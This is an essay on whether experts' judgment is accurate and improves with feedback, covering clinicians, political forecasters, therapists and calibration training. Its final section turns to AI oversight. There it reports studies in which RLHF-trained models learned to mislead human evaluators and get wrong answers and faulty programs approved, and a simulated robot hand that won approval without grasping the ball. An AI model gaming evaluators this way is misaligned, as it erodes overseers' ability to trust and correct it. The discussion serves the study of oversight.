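| Equal weights | A list of relevant cues and the direction of each | An irrelevant cue or a wrong direction |

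In Goldberg's study, averaging the clinicians' ratings raised the correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, while modelling a single clinician raised it to 0.31. But averaging required every clinician to rate every patient. Modelling the average brought no further gain, probably because averaging 29 people's ratings had already removed most of the noise.

Equal weights can also settle a dispute about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and identified three aims in their answers: stopping an attacker from firing back, avoiding serious injury, and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated how well each bullet met each aim, without having to say which bullet was best. Because the policymakers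 couldn't agree on how important each aim was, the researchers weighted all three equally. According to Dawes, this identified a bullet with more stopping power than the standard one and less risk of injury, and the city adopted it. No outcome could have shown that equal weights were correct, because the weights expressed what people wanted.

When there is a fact to predict, these aids improve a judgment only if it was already partly right. In the lens model, a judge whose use of the cues has no relation to the outcome has a G of zero, and so does a consistent model of her. A model of an astrologer, for example, would be more consistent than the astrologer but no more accurate. If G is negative, consistency makes the predictions worse. With a G of −0.3 in the predictable task above, the judge's achievement is −0.168 and her model's is −0.24.

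Goldberg argued that models should also outperform judges where outcomes are unknown, since they did so where he could check. This is reasonable for random error, which makes judgments less accurate in any field where they have some validity. But it gives no way to choose which judge to model. Goldberg found that his clinicians' consistency was unrelated to their accuracy, and that agreement with the group was only a partial guide. Models of clinicians close to the average performed about as well as the average itself, while models of those further from it were either much better or much worse. He could not have told which without the diagnoses. He therefore suggested modelling the average, or the clinician closest to it, which avoids the worst judges but also passes over the best.

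## How good are political experts at forecasting?

Researchers could test clinicians against formulas because they had records of many predictions and their outcomes. Political experts seldom leave such records. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) points out that an expert who says something "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance, depending on context. If the event doesn't happen, the expert can still say that it almost did or eventually will. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking political experts for numerical probabilities, which leave less room for such defences. He published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

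### Tetlock's study of 284 experts

Tetlock asked 284 experts to forecast events such as interstate wars, the break-up of multi-ethnic states and the growth of emerging markets, sometimes up to five years ahead. In 1988, for example, he asked whether apartheid would end without violence and whether a coup would remove Gorbachev. Tetlock and colleagues count about 29,000 predictions, while WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives more than 82,000. The typical question had three possible outcomes, so the larger figure probably comes from counting the probability of each outcome separately.

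The experts were overconfident. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when they gave an event a 90% chance, it happened about 70% of the time. They were also no more accurate in their own specialty than people forecasting outside theirs. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules predicting that the recent past would continue beat the experts, and more sophisticated statistical models beat them by a wide margin.

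One reason may be that people expect more short-term change than occurs, as Tetlock said in the interview. An expert who does this can lose to a crude rule even if she knows something useful. Suppose that 10 of 100 governments fall within a year. A rule that gives every government a 90% chance of surviving has a Brier score of 0.09. An expert gives 30 governments that worry her only a 60% chance of surviving, and 6 of them fall. She gives the other 70 a 95% chance, and 4 of them fall. She has picked out the riskier governments, but she scores about 0.098, slightly worse than the rule.

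The experts' style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their specialty did. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, such as the power of free markets, from foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes were better at both calibration and discrimination. *Expert Political Judgment* reports that when events surprised them, foxes moved their probabilities about 59% as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, required, while hedgehogs moved only 19% as far. If the rule required a change from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would stop at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%.

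Tetlock's study measured only forecasting, and he thinks political experts are very good at other things, such as asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. Some readers drew broader conclusions than the study supports. The British politician Michael Gove, who said during the Brexit debate that Britain had had enough of experts, cited the findings as a reason to doubt experts. Econlib (2005) also objected that Tetlock had asked about controversial questions, so the results don't show that experts are overconfident about their field's core findings.

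Tetlock's study also doesn't show how well experts could forecast under better conditions. He had to promise them anonymity to get them to take part, so their individual successes and failures weren't public. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, add that the experts weren't rewarded for accuracy or trained in probability, had little practice, and didn't get prompt, clear feedback.

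The averages also combine short-range and long-range forecasts. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy declined as they looked further ahead, approaching chance at about five years. So the popular claim that experts do no better than guessing is closer to the truth for distant events than for near ones.

### Is the task impossible?

Kahneman and Klein concluded from the experts' failure to beat newspaper readers that large historical developments are too complex to forecast, and they called the task of long-term forecasting "simply impossible."

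The baseball scouts showed that experts can fail at a task that is more predictable than their record suggests, and Tetlock's results suggest that this may also be true of political forecasting. Both foxes and statistical models told likely events from unlikely ones better than hedgehogs did, so at least some of the events were partly predictable from information available at the time. However, this advantage might come mostly from the shorter-term forecasts, in which case Kahneman and Klein could still be right about the longer-term ones.

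### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a larger test, a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events most accurately. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, won.

IARPA wrote the questions so that nobody could dispute the answers. One question was whether there would be a "significant" outbreak of H5N1 bird flu in China in 2012, defined as at least 20 infected people and five casualties. Most questions had to resolve within a year. IARPA also tried to exclude events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, because it considered these too easy. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers in the project made almost 500,000 forecasts on 344 questions, which stayed open for 114 days on average. The volunteers could revise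 their forecasts at any time.

The tournament used the original form of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all possible outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. For a yes-or-no question, this is twice the score used earlier. Someone who gave a 75% chance to an event that happened would score 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. Forecasters received updated scores whenever a question closed, and leaderboards showed how they ranked.

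Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 of these volunteers over the first two years. Their average score was 0.30, while giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.53. Equal chances are an easier standard to beat than the one Tetlock's experts failed to meet, because they don't account for even obvious regularities, such as most sitting presidents remaining in office for another month.

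The volunteers' calibration was more impressive. Moore and colleagues found that they were 65.4% sure of their answers on average and were right 63.3% of the time. Their calibration was worst when they were certain, and events they called 100% certain happened only 84% of the time. Moore and colleagues also compare the volunteers' average Brier score in the last week before each question closed, 0.14, with the 0.13 that meteorologists averaged on next-day precipitation forecasts. But the two groups forecast different things, and the news may have largely settled many of the volunteers' questions by the last week, so the scores don't show that world events are as easy to forecast as rain.

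The best evidence of skill is that the same people kept doing well. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues picked out the 100 most accurate and 100 least accurate forecasters. They adjusted the scores for question difficulty, so nobody could gain by choosing easy questions. Over the remaining 174 questions, the two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart on average. The gap would have disappeared if the early differences had been luck.

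These results contradict the view that political events are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast skilfully. They also show that people can be skilled at a task with several of the features that Shanteau associated with poor performance, including changing conditions, delayed feedback and a lack of tested decision aids. But they don't refute Kahneman and Klein, whose claim concerned long-term forecasts. The project also differed from Tetlock's earlier study in its questions, incentives, feedback and participants, so we can't tell from comparing the two which of these differences mattered most.

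### Selection, training and feedback

Tetlock and colleagues estimate how much several parts of the project's method contributed to its accuracy.

| Part of the method | Estimated contribution | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | About 10% of the advantage over other groups' forecasters | Comparison between research groups |
| Training in probability | About 10% | Random assignment |
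| Teams and prediction markets | About 10% | Comparison with people working alone |
| Better ways of combining forecasts | A further 35% | Comparison with a simple average |

The training took less than an hour. Among other things, it taught people to begin with a comparison class, by asking how often similar events had happened before. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters in each of four years. Because the project assigned people to training at random, this is good evidence that the training caused the improvement. It is less clear which lesson helped. In the fourth year, forecasts were more accurate when people reported using comparison classes, but people chose when to use them, and may have done so on questions where good comparisons were easy to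 find.

Training mainly reduced overconfidence, and working in a team mainly improved accuracy. In the study by Moore and colleagues, people who worked alone without training were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points. Overconfidence was 2.0 points with training alone, 2.8 with teamwork alone, and 0.7 with both.

The effect of selection is harder to isolate. Each year the project took the top 2% of its forecasters, called them superforecasters and put them in elite teams. People chosen for an outstanding result usually do worse the next time, because part of their success was luck. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters avoided this decline two years in a row. But the project, like the funder whose money helped her applicants succeed, also changed the people it selected, by giving them talented teammates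 and a flattering title. The benefits of an elite team could have hidden some decline. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing how such people would do without the title.

The comparison of the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters leaves out the elite teams, so it avoids this problem, but it has a milder version. People in ordinary teams or with training were more likely to start well and mostly kept those advantages. Judging by their correlations with accuracy, though, teamwork (0.30) and training (0.17) together explain only about 12% of the differences in accuracy between people in the study by Mellers and colleagues. Scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy. Whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs was not significantly related to accuracy, although a single question may be a poor way to tell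 which someone is.

The evidence is weakest for the feedback part of the method, because everyone received scores and there was no comparison group. If the scores taught people to forecast, those who had already taken part for a year should have beaten newcomers, but Chang and colleagues found no significant advantage. Among untrained forecasters, veterans and newcomers both averaged 0.39 in the second year. In the third year, veterans did slightly worse, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.33 for newcomers (lower scores are better). Moore and colleagues found that calibration improved during each tournament year, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

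People who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, which Chang and colleagues interpret as a benefit of focused practice. But someone who revises a forecast every week also uses more recent news than someone who forecasts once, so the result may reflect effort and newer information more than learning from feedback.

The largest gain in the table came from how the project combined forecasts, and it didn't require any individual to improve. The best method gave more weight to some forecasts than others and pushed the combined probability towards 0% or 100%. Suppose several people each say 70%, for different reasons. Someone who knew all their reasons should be more than 70% sure. One way to adjust for this is to square the odds, so that 7 to 3 (70%) becomes 49 to 9 (about 84%). But if everyone had read the same newspaper article, this adjustment would make the group overconfident.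 The project needed past questions with known answers to find out how far to push the probability.

Atanasov (2023) describes later work suggesting that a crowd's accuracy may depend more on its members' skill than on how their forecasts are combined.

### Intelligence analysts

Superforecasters came from fields such as law, pharmacy and photography, and none were specialists in the subjects they forecast. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which superforecasters did about 30% better than US intelligence analysts on the same questions. The gap could come from better forecasters or from a better way of combining their forecasts.

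Intelligence analysts can nevertheless forecast well in their ordinary work. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what happened. Both calibration and discrimination were very good. The analysts' errors were usually due to underconfidence, whereas Tetlock's experts had been overconfident. Yet intelligence agencies had rarely scored their forecasts, and mostly expressed probabilities in words.

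The analysts may have done well because their questions were easier. Analysts often choose what to forecast, and a report may contain many statements that any specialist would consider safe. IARPA tried to keep such questions out of its tournament. Mandel and Barnes found better discrimination on easier forecasts, so the mix of questions affects how good the analysts look. Easier questions could also explain how analysts can do well in their own reports and still lose to superforecasters in a tournament.

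Accountability may also have helped. Tetlock's experts were anonymous, while an analyst has to defend a forecast to superiors and policymakers who may remember it. This would make people more careful, which fits the finding that analysts were more underconfident about forecasts that mattered more for policy. Analysts also get feedback without scores, since someone who follows a country every day will usually learn whether its government fell. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't, which could be because they had learned from such feedback or because agencies promote better forecasters. The study can't separate these explanations, but it shows that good calibration is possible without routine scoring.

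Scoring could still have improved the forecasts. When Mandel and Barnes adjusted the probabilities to correct for the analysts' caution, much of the underconfidence disappeared. Like Foster and Hart's method, this correction required collecting the outcomes first.

### Forecasts for years and decades ahead

Evidence about longer periods is scarce because few researchers collected suitable forecasts long enough ago. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

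The nuclear result is evidence that some long-term political forecasting is possible. But the researchers deliberately chose things that rarely change, and a country usually needs years and visible facilities to build a bomb. The result therefore gives little reason to trust a 25-year forecast of wars or revolutions. There are also few independent outcomes, since one event, such as the collapse of the Soviet Union, can decide many border questions at once.

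Scoring long-range forecasts before their deadline can be misleading. Suppose experts forecast whether each of 100 events will happen within 25 years, and 20 eventually do. After five years, perhaps four have happened. Only those four questions can be scored, because the other events could still happen. On the simpler 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, a forecaster who said 20% for every event scores 0.64 on those four, while one who said 90% scores 0.01. After 25 years, their scores on all 100 questions are 0.16 and 0.65, so the early scores favored the worse forecaster. An evaluator can avoid this by asking at the start for separate probabilities for five, ten and 25 years, and scoring each set only when its period ends.

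### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, compared some short-term forecasts about AI with results in its 2026 reports. The median expert had forecast a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, but an AI system scored 33%. The forecast and the score may not refer to the same set of problems, so part of the gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

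If the gap is real, the experts expected too little change, the opposite of the short-term error that Tetlock describes. A rule that assumes the recent past will continue could predict either that scores will stay where they are or that they will keep rising at the same rate. These predictions differ greatly in a fast-moving field, so an evaluator who wants to compare experts with such a rule has to choose the version before seeing the results.

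One missed forecast can't establish that AI experts generally underestimate progress. Even ten misses on different programming and mathematics tests would be weaker evidence than they seem, because one improved model can raise all the scores together. More results of this kind could show how well experts forecast test scores. They would be much weaker evidence of how well the same experts forecast AI's effects on employment or politics in 2050, because those effects also depend on what companies, governments and voters do with AI.

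## Does giving experts feedback improve their judgment?

The Good Judgment Project could not show whether receiving scores improved people's forecasting, because everyone received them. Comparing professions has a similar weakness, since weather forecasters and doctors differ in many ways besides the feedback they get. Researchers can learn more by following the same practitioners for years, or by giving people feedback they didn't have before and measuring how their judgment changes.

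### What years of practice add

Clinicians tend to believe that their judgment improves with experience. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White et al., 2009) pooled studies of 4,607 clinicians and found that those with more clinical or educational experience were only slightly more accurate. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations (d = 0.12). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen experienced clinician would be more accurate than a randomly chosen less experienced one about 53% of the time. A follow-up on newer studies, with 6,685 clinicians, found a d of 0.16.

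A study would need about 1,100 clinicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small (d = 0.12). A small study that finds no benefit from experience is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

The evidence on whether physicians improve with experience is mixed. *Systematic review*, which covers research on physicians' years in practice and the quality of their care, found only one study (2% of the total) in which physicians with more years in practice did better on every outcome. But according to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, emergency physicians with more than a year and a half of experience were less likely to make errors. Both results would make sense if physicians improve quickly at first and then stop. Larrick and Feiler report that people stop improving when their practice no longer challenges them, so thousands of hours of elementary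 cases won't make someone a master diagnostician.

Most of this research compares different people at one point in time. *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016; not the Goldberg who built models of 29 clinicians) followed the same therapists over time, using the records of 170 therapists and 6,591 patients at a US university's counselling centre. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, relationships and daily life before every session, and therapists could look at the scores whenever they liked. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists didn't systematically get the hardest cases.

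Patients improved by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as in clinical trials. But that improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations for each year a therapist had been in the data. The researchers calculate that this amounts to one fewer success a year among every 148 patients. The decline remained when they adjusted for factors such as the severity of patients' problems and the therapist's age and caseload.

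Results improved over time for 67 of the 170 therapists, or 39%. Half the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, so chance alone would make many of their averages drift up or down, and the 39% can't be taken as the share who became more skilled. Therapists did get better at keeping patients. The odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% with each year of experience. This might have made experienced therapists look worse if the patients they persuaded to stay were hard to help, but the decline in results remained when the researchers also adjusted for early departures.

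The study followed therapists for less than five years on average, and half of them for under three. Most had seen patients before they entered the data, so they may already have made their fastest progress. Germer and colleagues (2022) repeated the study and found largely no association between experience and results. The evidence that therapists don't improve on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that they get worse.

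Goldberg led a second longitudinal study, of therapists with a clearer system of feedback, and its results suggested that they can improve with experience. But the two groups of therapists may have differed in other ways, so comparing the studies can't show that the feedback was responsible.

### A profession without expertise?

In *Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2014), Tracey, Wampold and colleagues reviewed research on therapists' decisions and results, and judged it reasonable to call psychotherapy a profession without expertise. They argue that therapists don't get better with practice, though they don't dispute that therapy helps patients. They attribute the lack of improvement to a lack of good information about results.

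Several psychologists published replies, and Tracey, Wampold and colleagues answered four of them in *Improving Expertise in Psychotherapy* (2015). Hendlin took offence at the implication that no therapist is an expert. Tracey and colleagues responded that some individuals may well be, but that they were asking whether experience improves the profession as a whole. Another reply pointed out that they had ignored supervision, the most common way of improving practice. They answered that most supervision takes place during training, and that they were writing about the decades afterwards.

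The most important disagreement was about what counts as expertise. Shanteau, whose lists of good and poor performers appeared earlier, replied with Weiss that a profession can meet either of two standards, coherence (agreement with accepted theory and practice) or correspondence (agreement with an external reality). They thought psychotherapy met the coherence standard and suggested that this might be the appropriate one for it. Tracey and colleagues insist on correspondence, and the evidence they cite supports them. When experts watch therapists at work and rate their competence, the ratings generally don't predict how patients do, although some evidence supports such ratings in the treatment of depression. Without that link, following accepted practice doesn't show that a therapist helps patients, just as consistency doesn't show that an astrologer is accurate.

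Hill and colleagues later proposed eight ways to identify expert therapists, including experience and self-assessment, in a paper that Reese (2017) describes as written largely in response to Tracey's group. Hill's group suggested that the experts might be the top 10% of therapists. Tracey's group objected that there will always be a top 10%, even if nobody in it is effective.

But their own standard is hard to apply to one person. Patients' results depend mostly on the patients, and in Goldberg's data the choice of therapist accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much people improved. If we rank therapists by their patients' average improvement and each has 19 patients, only about 16% of the variation in those averages will reflect real differences between therapists. Each would need about 100 patients for that share to reach half. A therapist who tracks her own average to see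 whether she is improving has the same problem.

### Monitoring patients' progress

Tracey and colleagues want therapists to receive three comparisons: how a patient has changed since the last session, how that patient compares with the therapist's other patients, and how the therapist's results compare with those of colleagues. They also want therapists to receive results from six months to a year after treatment ends, which therapists rarely see. Some clinics already give therapists regular scores, and this is associated with better results for patients. But as of 2015, researchers had not shown that the scores made individual therapists better over time.

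Feedback can improve an expert's results while it is available without teaching her anything lasting. Suppose a therapist helps 50 of every 100 patients without progress scores and 56 with them, because the scores warn her when someone is getting worse and she changes the treatment. If she still helps 56 after five years, but drops back to 50 when the clinic stops collecting scores, her patients have benefited but she hasn't learned anything that lasts. If she has learned from the scores, she should keep some of the gain without them. A clinic that only wants better results may not care about the difference as long as it keeps collecting scores, but the difference matters a great deal when training people for work where no scores will be available.

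Therapists may also need to act on the information. Tracey and colleagues suggest that therapists form explicit hypotheses about a patient and look for evidence against them. They cite a study by Chow and colleagues in which the time therapists spent trying to improve their skills predicted their patients' results, but experience did not. However, therapists who spend their free time practising may differ from others in ways that also help their patients.

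### When feedback makes performance worse

Feedback can also lower performance. Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis, *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, combined 607 effect sizes based on 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it. Neither sampling error nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain these declines.

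Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps most when it keeps people's attention on the task, and helps less as it draws their attention to themselves. A radiologist who learns that she overlooked a shadow behind the heart knows where to look next time. If she learns only that she ranks ninth out of ten in her department, she may instead worry about her reputation or dispute the ranking. The theory was preliminary. The average of 0.41 also covers many kinds of performance, so it is a poor estimate of how much feedback would improve expert judgment.

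### Outcome feedback and cognitive feedback

Outcome feedback tells people what happened, for example that a patient did have pneumonia. Cognitive feedback tells them how the cues relate to outcomes and to their own judgments. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) divided it into three parts, which correspond roughly to the parts of the lens model:

- Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome, such as how much a fever raises the chance of pneumonia.
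- Cognitive information describes how the judge has been using the cues, such as how much weight she gives to a fever.
- Functional validity information describes how well her judgments match the outcomes.

Their review suggested that task information is the part that improves judgment.

People learn slowly from outcome feedback when outcomes are noisy. If 60% of patients with a certain sign relapse, and 40% of those without it, a physician who sees ten patients of each kind and counts the relapses perfectly still has about a one-in-four chance of finding that the patients with the sign relapse no more often than the others. The sign would then look useless or even reassuring. With a hundred patients of each kind, the chance falls to about one in 400. Learning is harder for real physicians, who don't count perfectly and whose patients have many signs at once. Telling a physician the two percentages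 could save her years, but calculating them would require the records of many patients.

Noise also makes it hard to stick to a good rule. Even if the physician always uses the sign correctly, she will be wrong for 40% of her patients, and each mistake can look like a reason to try something else. In one set of experiments, participants judged prospective jurors and could consult an equation that classified 77% of them correctly. They seldom looked at it, were less accurate than the equation, and were highly overconfident. Neither telling them the outcomes nor giving them ordinary feedback on their calibration reduced their overconfidence. A stronger form of calibration feedback did, and it also led them to rely more on the equation and judge more accurately.

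Different kinds of feedback can improve different parts of a judgment. Another experiment gave some people performance feedback, which compares their stated confidence with how often they were right, and others task information. Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but didn't improve discrimination. Task information improved discrimination but made people more overconfident, perhaps because they felt they understood the task. An expert who needs both skills may therefore need both kinds of feedback.

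Drawing attention to separate cues doesn't always help experts. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees were more accurate when they first read a list of the features in the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, even though everything on it was true. The experienced doctors' own way of looking seemed to guide them to the relevant features, and the list seemed to interfere by including irrelevant ones. Task information would at least tell them which features matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that what helps a beginner will help an expert.

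### Training people to be calibrated

Calibration is the quality researchers have tried hardest to teach with feedback. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *Training for calibration*, people stated 200 probabilities in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They learned a great deal, almost all of it from the first round of feedback. A second experiment, with three sessions, showed the same pattern. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

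The sudden improvement suggests that people learned a simple correction, such as saying 75% whenever they felt like saying 90%. If they had been gaining a deeper sense of what they knew, they would probably have kept improving for longer. The correction is much like Foster and Hart's repair, except that the forecaster does the arithmetic. *The effects of feedback and training on the performance* (1992) found a similar change in how people used numbers. Forecasters who received performance feedback switched from two-digit to one-digit probabilities, such as from 0.63 to 0.6, while those who received only outcomes did not.

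Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three or four hours and combines outcome and performance feedback with two techniques. In the first, a trainee imagines choosing between receiving $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel whose chance of paying $1,000 equals her stated confidence. If she prefers the wheel, she should lower her confidence. In the second, she assumes her answer is wrong and thinks of reasons why.

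Before and after the course, the analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. They gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true population, and they judged statements comparing two cities as true or false and said how confident they were. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in this average. The analysts had been overconfident about their ranges and became much less so (d = 1.17). They had been underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made this worse (d = 0.37). When Kelly and Mandel ignored the direction of the errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 19 points after the course, down from 33.

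Analysts who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly taught people to be less confident, whether or not they needed to be. The course encouraged this because it warned mostly about overconfidence, and because thinking of reasons why one is wrong tends to lower confidence. The study had no control group, so practice with the questions may explain some of the change. General-knowledge questions may also be a poor guide to analysts' everyday work, in which Mandel and Barnes had found underconfidence. If the course lowered confidence there too, it would make that underconfidence worse.

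Kelly and Mandel's review of earlier studies also shows that outcome feedback can help. Several studies found that it improved calibration, and one found that adding performance feedback brought no further benefit. In others, people overcorrected and became underconfident, or grew more confident because the answer seemed obvious once they had seen it. Performance feedback has a better record, though it has also failed in some studies.

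### How long the gains last

Most of the analysts took their second test within five days of finishing the course, so the large effect on their ranges may fade. The course encourages people to keep tracking and scoring their real estimates, which they can do only if they learn the answers. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants kept their improvement from one session to the next, but they received new feedback each time.

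The best evidence of a lasting benefit comes from the forecasting tournament, where the short training in probability improved accuracy over each year's questions. A habit it taught, such as starting from a comparison class, can help even on questions whose answers the expert never learns. Applying a learned correction for overconfidence to such questions is riskier, because if they become easier or the expert becomes more cautious, she has no results from which to learn that she should stop.

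## Which AI oversight tasks give overseers feedback?

Many people who check the work of AI systems may never learn whether they judged it correctly. A useful rule of thumb is that overseers can develop and prove their skill on tasks that have a verifier, such as a test suite or a proof checker, and can't on tasks that lack one. Both parts of this rule have important exceptions.

### Five oversight tasks

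The table rates five tasks on the conditions that helped distinguish weather forecasters from physicians and political experts. The ratings are based on the nature of each task, not on measurements, so a company that keeps good records might do better than the ratings.

| Task | Validity of the cues | Delay | Clarity of the result | Which results go missing | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
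| Checking a formal proof | High | Seconds or minutes | Very clear | Almost none | Very many |
| Reviewing a software patch with tests | Fairly high, if the tests fit the task | Minutes for the tests, months for bugs they miss | Clear for the tests, less so for overall quality | Later bugs in rejected patches | Many |
| Judging a research idea | Weak to moderate | Weeks or months | Moderate, because results depend on who does the work | Ideas that nobody tries | Many ideas, but few results per person |
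| Reviewing a long agent run | Unknown | Minutes to never | Often ambiguous | Mistakes that nobody notices | Many runs, but few alike |
| Judging a safety argument for deployment | Unknown | Months or years | Poor, because a lack of incidents doesn't prove safety | Systems that nobody releases | Few |

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. It can't test whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, so it will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Even the most checkable of the five tasks therefore still requires some expert judgment.

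The reviewer of a patch, a proposed change to software, sees the test results within minutes. She also learns about bugs that the tests missed, but only in patches she approved, much as the funder saw results only for the projects she funded.

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a long run, such as searching files, running commands and editing code. A reviewer then reads the log to judge whether the agent did anything wrong. If she overlooks a deleted backup, someone may discover the loss when they need the file, or nobody ever may. She can learn from the mistakes people discover, but she can't tell how many others she made.

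Reviewers of safety arguments get the poorest feedback. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer may write a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. Nobody finds out whether a rejected system would have caused harm, and approving a system reveals only a little more. Suppose each unsafe system has an independent 10% chance of causing a visible incident in its first year. A reviewer who wrongly approves ten of them has about a 35% chance of seeing no incidents that year, and could easily conclude that she judged all ten correctly.

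### Systems trained to win approval

An overseer who learns which cues indicate good work also needs those cues to stay valid. Weather forecasters can usually count on this, because clouds don't change when forecasters learn to read them. Auditors looking for fraud can't rely on it as much, because a dishonest manager may know what they check. Cues can also become unreliable for overseers of AI, even without any dishonesty, because developers often train AI systems on the judgments of people much like the overseers.

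The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, this training rewards those answers too.

Training a model to pass a reviewer's tests can make those tests weaker evidence that its programs are correct. In an invented example, a reviewer runs three simple tests on each of 100 programs. All 50 correct programs pass, and so do 10 of the 50 faulty ones, so a program that passes is correct 83% of the time. The developer then trains the model to pass tests of this kind. When the reviewer runs the same tests on a new set with the same mix, all 50 correct programs still pass, but so do 40 of the 50 faulty ones. A program that passes is now correct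 only 56% of the time, so the reviewer's record on the earlier programs is a poor guide to her accuracy on the new ones.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens with real evaluators. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long passages, and 10 students who knew Python to judge programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more when they were right. They saw output from the same model before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. The researchers could score these judgments because careful readers without a time limit had already determined the right answers, and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

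| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs they accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on people's judgments of similar answers | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

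Evaluators approved the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although it was hardly more correct. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on them and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators weren't making less effort. In the first row, the evaluators chose between two answers and ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

Their comments help explain why. Before training, faulty programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, and many contained familiar mistakes, such as reading past the end of a list. After training, faulty programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests. In one example, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators tried, although it passed 27% of the full set and the original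 model's program passed 58%. In the question task, some of the original model's arguments were easy to reject because they contradicted themselves. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, even when they defended a wrong answer.

This is an early result from two small models, far weaker than the systems people oversee today, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. The programming reward was also artificial. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the full set, although a developer who had the full set would probably use all of it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for approval, the models became more correct and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often, which supports the view that the reward caused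 the problem.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, treat this result as one of several examples of a general problem. In another example, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball it was supposed to grasp. Lang and Forré propose modelling what evaluators believe they saw. A developer who knows that an evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball can then reward actually holding it, as the evaluator wanted. The proposal is theoretical so far, and a developer who shares the evaluator's mistaken belief might not think to include it in the model.

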